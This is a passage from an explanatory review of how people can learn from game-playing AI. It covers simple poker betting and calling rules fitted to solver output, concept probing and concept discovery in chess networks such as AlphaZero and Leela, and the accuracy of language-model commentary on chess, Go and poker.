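- **80-20 Rule:** if your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's range, check or make an extremely small bet.
- **All-In Rule:** if your hand beats 95% of the opponent's range, and at least 10% of that range is strong, bet everything.

The condition about strong hands makes sense, because a huge bet earns extra money only if the opponent sometimes has a hand worth calling with. In the branch where the opponent almost never has one, the tree gives a bet of about $2.36 instead of $2.93.

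The solution for equally likely cards provides a quick check on both rules. Cards 3 to 8 beat between 22% and 78% of the opponent's possible cards, and the solution checks with four of them and bets $0.10 and $0.30 with the other two. This fits the 80-20 Rule well. With a 10, however, the solution bets $1.80, not the $3 required by the All-In Rule. Neither rule covers the 1 and the 2, the cards the solution bluffs with. A player who used only these rules would make large bets only with excellent hands, and an observant opponent would fold to those bets.

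The bluffs are missing partly because this type of tree predicts a single bet size for each hand. Its leaf values are not multiples of 10 cents, so they appear to be averages. If a strategy checks a hand 25% of the time and bets $3 otherwise, its average bet with that hand is $2.25, an amount it never bets.

Ganzfried and Yusuf also measured *exploitability*, which is how much less a strategy wins against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Never bluffing in the first example has an exploitability of $0.375. Trees of depth 5 had exploitabilities between $0.09 and $0.21, and those that predict a single bet size were the most exploitable. The researchers call these values low because the largest possible bet is $3, but they are losses of 9% to 21% of the $1 pot per hand.

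### How often to call

A player facing a bet can use the *pot odds* to decide whether to call if the opponent's strategy is known. Calling a $10 bet into a $30 pot wins $40 or loses $10, so it is profitable with any hand that wins more than 20% of the time. Against an unknown opponent, many strong players instead call often enough to stop the opponent from profiting with bluffs.

Suppose player 2 calls a fraction c of the time. A hopeless bluff loses b when player 2 calls and wins P when player 2 folds, so it breaks even when

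−b × c + P × (1 − c) = 0, which gives c = P/(b + P).

This is the *minimum defence frequency*, or MDF. It is 75% for the $10 bet into a $30 pot, 67% for any half-pot bet and 50% for a bet the size of the pot. If player 2 calls less often than this, player 1 can profit by bluffing with every weak hand.

But calling at the MDF can't always be right. If player 1 always has a 10 and player 2 always has a 1, player 2 should never call. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, therefore add a measure of who has the better cards. Player 1's *range advantage* (RA) is

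RA = chance that player 1's card is higher + ½ × chance that the cards are equal.

It is 0.5 when neither player is ahead and 1 when player 1 always has the better card.

They used a similar ten-card game in which player 2 can also bet after a check, and both players can hold the same card. For each of three bet sizes (half, three quarters and all of the pot), they solved 100,000 games with random ranges and recorded how often player 2 called in the solution. They then looked for a formula that predicts this frequency. The table gives each formula's mean squared error, and the last column gives the square root of that error, which is the typical error in percentage points.

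| Predicted calling frequency | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| MDF | 0.0086 | 9.3 points |
| 0.904 MDF + 0.014 | 0.0068 | 8.2 points |
| MDF − 0.5 RA + 0.25 | 0.0048 | 6.9 points |
| min(MDF, MDF − 0.5 RA + 0.25) | 0.0032 | 5.7 points |
| Same, but 1 − RA when RA is above 0.75 | 0.0024 | 4.9 points |
| Quadratic formula in MDF and RA | 0.0015 | 3.8 points |

Ganzfried and Chiswick recommend the fourth formula because its numbers are easy to remember. "Min" means the smaller of the two values. Under this rule, a player calls at the MDF unless the opponent has the range advantage, in which case the player lowers that frequency by half the amount by which RA exceeds 0.5. Ganzfried and Chiswick describe this as an improvement of over 60% on the MDF, which is the reduction in squared error; the typical error falls by about 39%.

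For a pot-sized bet, the MDF is 50%. The next table compares the recommended rule with the more complicated formulas. The last column uses the quadratic −1.760 RA² + 1.316 RA + 0.275, which was fitted only to pot-sized bets.

| Range advantage | Recommended rule | With the extra case | Quadratic for pot-sized bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 40% | 33% |
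| 0.8 | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 10% | 3% |

At an RA of 0.7, the rule gives 0.5 − 0.35 + 0.25, or 40%, about 7 points more than the quadratic. At 0.8, the paper's example, it gives 35%, while the extra case and the quadratic both give about 20%. The simple rule therefore calls much too often when the opponent is far ahead. Random ranges seldom give one player such a large advantage, so these mistakes have little effect on the average error. The extra case is the most useful addition to the rule for a player to remember.

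Someone using the rule also has to estimate both ranges, which is a large part of the skill in poker. Small errors in RA usually have a fairly small effect. Misjudging it by 0.1 changes the recommended frequency by at most 5 points, except in the extra case, when RA is above 0.75. There, the same mistake changes the frequency by 10 points, and by more if it takes the estimate across 0.75.

### Frequency errors and money

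The error figures measure how far a formula is from the solver's calling frequency, not how much money it would lose. Suppose the pot and the bet are both $1. Player 2 always has a 5, while player 1 has a 10 in 70% of hands and a 1 in the rest. The range advantage is 0.7, so under the rule, player 2 would call 40% of the time. But player 2 should never call. Even if player 1 bluffs with every 1, a call wins $2 in 30% of hands and loses $1 in 70%, an average loss of 10 cents. Calling 40% of the time therefore loses an average of 4 cents a hand.

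In a second case, player 1 has a 10 or a 1 equally often. The right calling frequency is 50%, which matches the rule. If player 2 calls only 40% of the time, player 1 can bluff with every 1 and gain an extra 5 cents a hand. This 10-point error costs more than the 40-point error in the first case, so a formula with a smaller average error could still lose more money. Ganzfried and Chiswick don't report the exploitability of their rule.

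A game can also have several equilibria. In some of the solved games, player 1 never bets, so player 2 never has to call. Any calling frequency that gives player 1 no reason to start betting is then equally correct, and the solver returns one of them arbitrarily. A formula can therefore be marked wrong for giving a different frequency from the solver's. The researchers suggest that the existence of several equilibria may also explain why some calling frequencies in their data are above the MDF.

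Kuhn poker, a three-card game often used in research, has infinitely many equilibria. Both players put in $1, and the only possible bet is another $1. Ganzfried (2021) explains in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* that the first player can choose any number α from 0 to 1, bet a 3 with probability α, and bluff with a 1 with probability α/3. The choice of α also affects how often the first player later calls with a 2. This player always checks at first when α = 0, even with a 3, the best card, but always bets a 3 when α = 1. Someone shown only one of these strategies might wrongly conclude that a player should always check a 3 at first, or should never do so.

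It is less clear how exactly a person has to follow the proportions. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) discusses poker programs that simplify their mixes, for example by always playing the most probable action. Such changes have consistently improved results, and dropping the rarer actions even made one limit hold'em program less exploitable. Little theory explains this, but the strategies came from simplified versions of the game, so some of the small probabilities may have been by-products of the simplification. Rounding an exact solution, however, can lose money. In the first example, raising the bluffing frequency from 75% to 100% costs player 1 $0.375 a hand against an opponent who notices, but nothing against one who keeps calling a quarter of the time. A player therefore can't tell from results against a fixed opponent whether the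 mix is right.

### Exact rules for games that vary

The calling rule is an approximation fitted to many solutions. In his 2021 paper, Ganzfried looks for short rules that give an exact equilibrium for any values of the game's parameters, such as the number of cards in the deck. Each rule in what he calls a *parametric decision list* tests these parameters and gives a strategy, which may include a formula for how often to take each action. He judges a list by its number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule and how much it loses compared with the best possible strategy.

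One example is a simplified version of the final round of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Player 1 has 5 points and player 2 has 3. Each secretly bets some of their points on answering a question correctly, and whoever finishes with more points wins. The details that vary are p₁ and p₂, the players' chances of a correct answer. If both chances are strictly between 0 and 1, player 1 needs only two rules. If p₂ is at least ½, bet 2 points. Otherwise, bet 1 point with probability

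x = (1 − p₁)(1 − 2p₂)/(1 − p₁ + p₁p₂)

and 2 points the rest of the time. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, x is 0.08/0.64, so player 1 should bet 1 point 12.5% of the time. A contestant with a calculator could follow this, but the formula doesn't make it obvious why the answer is 12.5%.

The rules are easier to understand for Kuhn poker with any number of cards. In a version where hands can take any value from 0 to 1, the first player bets with the best third and the worst ninth of hands. The second player calls a bet with the best two thirds and, after a check, bets with the best half and the worst sixth. The pot P is $2 and the bet b is $1, so both betting rules have b/(b + P) = 1/3 as many bluffs as strong bets. The second player calls at the minimum defense frequency (MDF). Neither player has to randomize, because the deal determines whether they have a bluffing hand.

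With a finite deck, a cutoff can fall in the middle of a card, so the player has to randomize between actions when holding that card. With ten cards, for example, the second player calls with a 5 or better. After a check, they bet with a 1 or with a 7 or better, and half the time with a 2 or a 6. Ganzfried found no exploitable error, beyond rounding, in any deck from 3 to 500 cards. One boundary probability requires a running total, which is awkward to include in the list of rules.

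Copying the nearest solved game worked much less predictably. Ganzfried tested it on random games with two choices for each player and payoffs between −1 and 1. The average exploitability was 0.013 with 2 stored games, rose to 0.159 with 20, and fell to 0.008 with 100,000. A list of five rules solves every such game exactly. The first four look for a pair of choices that neither player would want to switch from, and the fifth gives how often to make each choice if there is no such pair. Ganzfried found these lists by mathematical analysis, which may not be possible for larger games. He leaves finding them automatically and testing them with people to future work.

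### A sparse tree for full hold'em

For no-limit hold'em itself, Wang and colleagues collected more than 250 million decisions from a commercial solver and fitted a tree designed for mixed strategies. At every node, the tree divides a hand's probability among the branches instead of sending the hand down only one. Each leaf is marked with a single action. If 60% of the probability ends at leaves marked "bet" and 40% at leaves marked "check", the tree bets 60% of the time. To keep the tree readable, the researchers limited each node to five of the 156 available inputs.

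The restriction makes the tree less accurate. The final tree's probabilities for the possible actions differ from the solver's by an average of 0.087, compared with 0.031 for a tree whose nodes can use all the inputs. With three possible actions, 0.087 is equivalent to moving about 13% of the probability from one action to another. The error can be much larger for individual hands. On a board of 4, 3 and 3, the tree bets 34% of the time with the ten and nine of clubs, while the solver bets 65% of the time. With the ten and eight of hearts, both bet 60% of the time.

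Wang and colleagues also fitted trees of this kind to two simplified endgames, in which all the shared cards are visible, and calculated the trees' exploitability exactly. It was about 0.34% and 0.35% of the pot for trees limited to five inputs per node, compared with 0.13% and 0.15% for trees without the limit. These figures are far below the 9% to 21% for Ganzfried and Yusuf's trees, but the results aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues trained and selected their trees on the same two endgames, whereas the earlier trees had to handle ranges they had not seen.

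The hold'em tree is hard to use as advice mainly because of its inputs. Some are easy to see, such as the rank of a side card, but others come from the solver, including the hand's expected value and the difference in value between folding and calling. A player at the table doesn't have these values, and someone studying with the solver can already get the betting frequencies directly from it.

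## Can people learn concepts found inside a chess network?

Trees, programs and numerical rules all start from the moves an agent chooses. A neural network also computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns a position into a move. If a pattern in these numbers corresponds to an idea about chess, researchers may be able to find the idea and teach it to people.

The main experiments use AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely from games against itself. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with search.

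### Looking for ideas that people already have

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that chess players already use. They expressed each concept as a function that gives a number for any position. One function is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others measure how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. Many came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine.

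To check whether a layer of the network contains a concept, they trained a *linear probe*, which tries to calculate the concept from a weighted sum of the layer's activations:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, and the researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to up to 100,000 positions from human games. If the estimates are accurate in new positions, the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The weights define a direction, called a concept vector, in the space of possible activations.

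A probe might also succeed because the concept is easy to calculate from the board itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, and many of them did badly on both. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose through about the first ten of the 20 layers and then levelled off. Accuracy for Stockfish's measure of threats rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. The researchers also automatically split the activations into components without naming any concepts first, but they could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

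Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* for a different chess network with 270 million parameters. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. A low score doesn't prove that a concept is missing, because the network may hold it in a form the method can't detect.

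Probing AlphaZero at different stages of training shows when each concept appears. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's value estimate from human concepts. When the formula used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the fitted piece values came close to the usual textbook ones after 128,000 of the million training steps. When it used broader concepts, material (the total value of the pieces) and space began to matter by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after 8,000, and their influence grew substantially from about 32,000.

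Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw any of these results. He thought that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it valued the pieces more accurately, and that later versions were better at evaluating attacks on the king. His account, based only on the moves, agrees well with the probe results.

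### How AlphaZero's openings changed

White has 20 possible first moves, and at the start of training AlphaZero's network gave them all about the same probability. McGrath and colleagues measured this spread in bits, where n bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2ⁿ moves.

| | Spread of first moves | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
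| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top human games, late twentieth century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started by trying every opening move and gradually narrowed its choices, while human players at first opened almost exclusively with the king's pawn and gradually tried more moves. The two histories aren't fully comparable, because the human records come mostly from fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include games from early in its training, when it still played poorly.

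AlphaZero learned much of its opening knowledge quickly. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the total probability it gave to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from about 20% to 80%. Many human concepts became detectable in the network at around the same time, which may mean that they were necessary for recognising good openings.

Training AlphaZero again from a different random start could produce different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black's usual third moves are a pawn move (a6) and a knight move (Nf6), which many experts today consider equally good. After four training runs, two of the networks gave the pawn move 86% and 89% of the probability, while the other two gave the knight move 89% and 93%. Someone who studied only one of these networks could easily conclude that the move it gave less probability was bad.

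### Finding a concept that has no name

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people might not know. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one. A concept that distinguishes the two versions is probably one that AlphaZero learned late in training.

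For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with worse lines that the search had also considered. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those at the same depth along a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Many vectors may satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to leave most entries at zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros would also satisfy the conditions, so a practical version has to exclude it.)

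Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the search preferred one line to two others. One of those two, line B, shares its first move with the preferred line and then diverges.

| Line | Activations after move 1 | Activations after move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (2, 5, 1) | (3, 6, 1) |
| Worse line A | (2, 1, 4) | (4, 2, 3) |
| Worse line B | (2, 5, 1) | (3, 4, 0) |

The vector (0, 1, 0) picks out the second activation, which is never lower on the preferred line than on the others. The vector (0, 0, −1) also separates the preferred line from A, but it fails against B because −1 is less than 0. Comparing the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different points therefore rules out vectors that fit by accident. The real layers are much larger, and one of the two Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations.

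Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these plans the inequality is reversed, so the preferred line has the lower score. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

This procedure produces many vectors, and some describe only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether each concept could be taught to another network. They first collected examples of each concept, which they call prototypes. These are positions where the concept's vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one.

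The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the examples. The researchers trained it to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same pupil on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped considerably less. After 50 passes through a small set of a concept's examples, a pupil could reach a level on that concept that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

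The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced its vector more accurately than the human ones, no matter how many directions the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both.

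"New" has a narrow meaning here, because the filter compares the games people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents them, with the games AlphaZero has played. An idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to use could therefore count as new.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then gave the examples to four of the world's best players, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The study had three phases:

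1. The player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with the lines that AlphaZero's search had calculated.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The puzzles were randomly divided between the first and third phases. The players never saw a name or description of any concept and did not know which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In each phase, the players also summarised their thinking in their own words.

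| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 points |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 points |

(The published table lists the fourth player's gain as 6%, but the scores beside it give a gain of 9 points.) Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

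The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses, all in whole numbers and adding up to 11 extra puzzles, the smallest possible standard error is about 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice that, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it, but the result is much less certain than the published figure implies. It also depends heavily on the first player, whose score started at zero and couldn't fall.

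### Would other puzzles have worked as well?

The players may have scored higher after the lesson because they got better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general, rather than because they learned these particular concepts. In the three puzzles that the paper discusses in detail, the solution is a quiet move that improves White's position, though another move looks more natural. In one, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. After seeing a dozen such solutions, a player might simply start to distrust the obvious move.

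Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players are less likely than weaker players to be influenced in this way, because they already look for surprising ideas. This is plausible, but the low scores in the first phase show that even these players had missed most of AlphaZero's ideas, which left plenty of room for a general hint to help.

A control group of other grandmasters, who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test, would have helped to settle the question. The researchers made this comparison for their pupil networks and found that random positions helped less, but they did not make it for people. Recruiting a control group would be hard because there are so few players at this level. An easier alternative would be to test each player on some concepts they had studied and some they had not, and see whether scores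 rose only on the studied concepts.

Another test would measure recognition instead of play. The position paper *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person understands a machine concept by asking them to predict its value for new cases. In the chess study, a grandmaster could have sorted new puzzles by whether they involved a given concept. A player who had learned only to distrust obvious moves would do badly, since every puzzle would have a surprising solution.

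### What the players could put into words

Once the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's plan for a position, they could explain it. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves the white queen to d2. A grandmaster commented that this stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects the f4 square, and puts the queen on a better square for advancing the b-pawn later. That advance exposes White's king, and the grandmaster called it "not natural". Other comments described the ideas as "clever" or "something new", and one player, among the best in the world, described a position as very complicated.

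A second puzzle for the same concept shows why AlphaZero's choices can be hard to find. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This detour draws the black pawn to h6, weakening the king's defences, although it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be losing.

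The published comments explain particular moves but don't give a rule that covers both puzzles. The researchers suggest that the concept uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the concept fully and that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. The player who studied this concept nevertheless went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

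The researchers also found statistical links between the new concept and two named concepts, space (the area of the board that a player controls) and recapturing pieces. These links give a rough idea of what the new concept is about, but a player couldn't use them to choose a move.

Schut and colleagues suggest that a new concept may need a new word, because existing words carry existing ideas. Alternatively, some vectors may not correspond to a single idea. Positions that satisfy the same inequalities share a direction in the network's activations, but people may see no similarity between them. Either way, the method gives learners puzzles but no rule. The researchers have published all the puzzles from the study, so other players can try them. They chose grandmasters because they thought only experts could learn this material, so weaker players might need a different kind of lesson.

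### Features from newer networks

Newer methods are designed to list many of a network's concepts at once. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the units one by one doesn't help much. *Transcoders* replace part of a layer with a stand-in that has thousands of possible features but uses only a few for any input. Training adjusts the features until the stand-in's output nearly matches the original's. Because so few features are active at once, each is more likely to have a single meaning.

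In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They also built a similar stand-in for the layers that pass information between squares. They guessed a feature's meaning from the squares where it was most active, then wrote a rule for that meaning and tested it by measuring *precision* (the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule) and *recall* (the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active).

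| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight is on this square | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The player's bishop can reach this square | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The queens can be exchanged here | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The opposing queen threatens checkmate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simplest descriptions fit very well, but those that would interest a player fit less well. The checkmate feature is inactive in 90% of the cases its description covers, and a third of its activations don't fit the description. Lin and colleagues attribute the missed cases to several features sharing one broad idea, with each responding only to some kinds of checkmate threat.

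Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, judged how consistent each feature's activations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and ordinary units 2.05. The transcoder features are therefore much easier to recognise, although recognising a pattern is easier than using it to find a better move.

Features may also help to explain a network's mistakes. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen. Even a very short search would find the checkmate, but without search, Leela's network gives the move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a different capture. Lin and colleagues weakened features and watched how the probabilities changed. They traced the mistake to the excessive influence of features related to defence around White's pawn on g2.

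Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, extracted 8,192 features from Maia-3, a newer relative of the beginner-like Maia engine. Maia-3 predicts which move a human player of a given rating will make, with 57.1% accuracy. Its network handles each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could see where on the board a feature was active. Many features correspond to familiar tactics such as forks and pins, while others made sense only once the researchers knew which squares were involved. They call these findings preliminary. Because the network learned from human games, its features may be more useful to a coach who wants to know what players notice at each level than to a grandmaster looking for new ideas.

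*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) describes a search for *shape patterns*, groups of stones whose combined effect on a Go network's value estimate differs from the sum of their separate effects. Earlier methods produced patterns with too many stones for people to learn, so the researchers designed theirs to find smaller ones. They then worked with professional players to see which patterns fitted the usual understanding of the game and which conflicted with it. The conflicting patterns are more promising for teaching because they could be ideas that professionals have missed, but they could also reflect errors in the network's value estimate. Telling these apart would require playing out the positions, then testing whether players who studied the patterns chose better moves than players who studied ordinary Go problems.

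## Can a language model put an agent's reasons into words?

A language model can write an explanation of a move in any chess position, but on its own it often gets the chess wrong. Most current systems therefore pair it with a strong engine, which supplies a move, an evaluation and an expected line of play. Some systems add concepts detected inside the engine's network. The language model then turns this material into prose.

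A language model's explanation of a move may contain false claims about the position. It may also be true but have nothing to do with how the engine chose the move, which is much harder to detect.

### Reasons borrowed from human players

The earliest systems learned to imitate human explanations. *Rationalization* (2017) introduced the idea of explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", using the arcade game Frogger. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), researchers asked people to play the game and say aloud why they made each move. Speech-recognition software transcribed the reasons, which the players could then correct. A neural network learned to translate a game situation and an action into a similar sentence, and the researchers used it to generate reasons for an artificial agent's moves.

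The network receives only the situation and the action, so it would give the same reason for any two agents that made the same move in the same situation. *Automated Rationale Generation* states that its rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". In a study described in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), 53 people watched videos of three agents that explained their actions in different styles. They valued explanations that were easy to understand and sounded human. These judgements show how plausible the explanations were, but the viewers could not know whether an agent had acted for the reason given.

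### Adding a chess engine

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, built a chess commentator that uses concept vectors. They scored 200,000 positions with Stockfish 8 for concepts such as king safety and passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn in their way). For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to separate the top 5% of positions from the bottom 5%, using activations from Leela Chess Zero's network. The classifier gives the concept vector v. To explain a move, the system calculates how much the move changes each concept's score:

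change = v · z(after the move) − v · z(before the move)

where z stands for the network's activations. The system passes the most affected concepts to the language model GPT-4o, along with the engine's evaluation and a list of attacks on the opponent's pieces.

Five experienced players, with an average online rating of 1776, judged comments on 50 moves. The first three rows of the table show their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the remaining rows show how often the players reported each kind of mistake.

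| | Human comments | GPT-4o | With engine | With engine and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Illegal move or non-existent piece | – | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Immediate tactics misjudged | – | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Long-term advantage misjudged | – | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Move or position wrongly evaluated | – | 32% | 30% | 34% |

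GPT-4o alone wrote much more fluently than the human commentators but was far less accurate. Adding the engine and the concepts raised its accuracy to about the human level, mainly by reducing simpler mistakes. It still made just as many mistakes on points that require a broader understanding of the position. The human comments came from an online forum and were not especially accurate, so matching them is a modest achievement.

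In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. Without the concepts from Leela's network, GPT-4o wrongly praised the move for avoiding exchanges. With them, it explained that the queen supports Black's passed pawn on c3 and prepares its advance. The human commentator gave a different reason, that exchanging rooks would give Black more chances to attack the king. The move comes from a game between people, so Leela's network had not chosen it. GPT-4o's second comment can therefore describe well what the move achieves, but it doesn't explain why anyone chose it.

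### How often are newer explanations right?

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model directly to Leela's network, so it can use the network's activations while it writes. The combined system, QUEEN, first learned to answer factual questions, such as which pieces can give check. It then went through seven rounds of training on explanations. In each round, QUEEN suggested three promising moves for a position and explained the position that followed each one. Another language model merged the three explanations into a single explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the merged texts that passed a check by Stockfish. Its rating on the chess website Lichess rose from an estimated 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730.

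Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to check QUEEN's moves, counting any move that lowered the expected win rate by 10% or more as a mistake. In 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's recommended move was not a mistake 97.1% of the time. However, its full predicted line was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time, so about a third of its explanations relied on a faulty line.

QUEEN's use of chess ideas was weaker still. The language model GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave it 2.76 out of 5 for using concepts such as forks and pins correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own explanations 3.61, though a model that grades itself may be biased. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board, and that the merging step can pass these errors on to the next round.

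For a more detailed check, *GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) split commentary on chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends into separate claims. A language model then checked each analytical claim, and each logical link between claims, against the state of the game. On average, the game supported 24.6% of what six language models wrote, compared with 78% for human commentators. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 43.9%.

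These models are no longer the strongest, and they worked with little or no step-by-step reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues allowed maximum reasoning on a sample of chess and Go positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 20.6% to 53.2%. The checker is also imperfect and agreed with human annotators on only about 81% of the links. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) tries to make checking more reliable for chess by giving the checker more than 15 software tools, which can find the attackers of a piece, play out moves or consult an engine. The checker must also confirm any causal connection. In the comment "the pawn is weak because its defender has moved away", both facts can be true even if the pawn is weak for another reason.

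Some comments are too vague for such checks to be much use. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a Go position in which the language model LoGos recommends playing at O4. A Go player would normally explain that this move cuts Black's stones apart and punishes Black for overreaching. LoGos instead wrote that the move neutralises Black's attack and builds a solid base, which isn't false but tells a student very little.

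Correct vocabulary isn't a reliable sign of a good move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, looked at GPT-4.1-mini's explanations of rook endings. The chosen move was correct 9.2% of the time when the explanation mentioned a theme typical of such endings, compared with 14.3% when it didn't. The samples are small, but they give no reason to trust a move more because its explanation sounds expert. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) notes that in Go, good moves can come with inaccurate explanations and misused terms.

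### Putting a mixed poker strategy into words

Poker solvers present a different problem, because their precise tables don't explain why two similar hands should be played differently. Human poker writing is little help, because it mostly covers memorable hands and ways to exploit weak opponents. Wang and colleagues, who built the sparse decision tree for hold'em, therefore used the tree to write explanations based on comparisons:

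1. They follow the hand they want to explain through the tree.
2. They look for a second hand, with the same shared cards and betting, that the solver plays very differently.
3. They find the branch where the two hands separate and the inputs that separate them.
4. They turn that difference into a written rule.

In one example, the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five, and a player with a ten and a nine faces a raise. Asked directly, a language model identified that only a seven would complete a straight, and it mostly folded. The solver mixes calls and raises here and never folds. The rule compares this hand with a jack and a four, which also needs a seven but should be folded. Among other differences, the ten and nine are the stronger draw because a seven gives them the best possible straight, while it gives the jack and four a straight that loses to any nine. With this rule, GPT-5.5's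 choices moved towards the solver's mixture.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules by putting them in the prompts of eight language-model configurations, with no extra training. Each configuration had to predict the solver's probabilities for a hand it had not seen. The last column of the table assumes three possible actions.

| Information given | Average error per action | Share of probability on the wrong action |
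|---|---|---|
| Situation and hand | 0.211 | 32% |
| Also the solver's numerical summaries | 0.256 | 38% |
| Also the hand's route through the tree | 0.173 | 26% |
| Also a rule comparing it with other hands | 0.100 | 15% |

With the rule, the models' most probable action matched the solver's 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. The raw numbers made the predictions worse, presumably because the models couldn't tell which numbers mattered.

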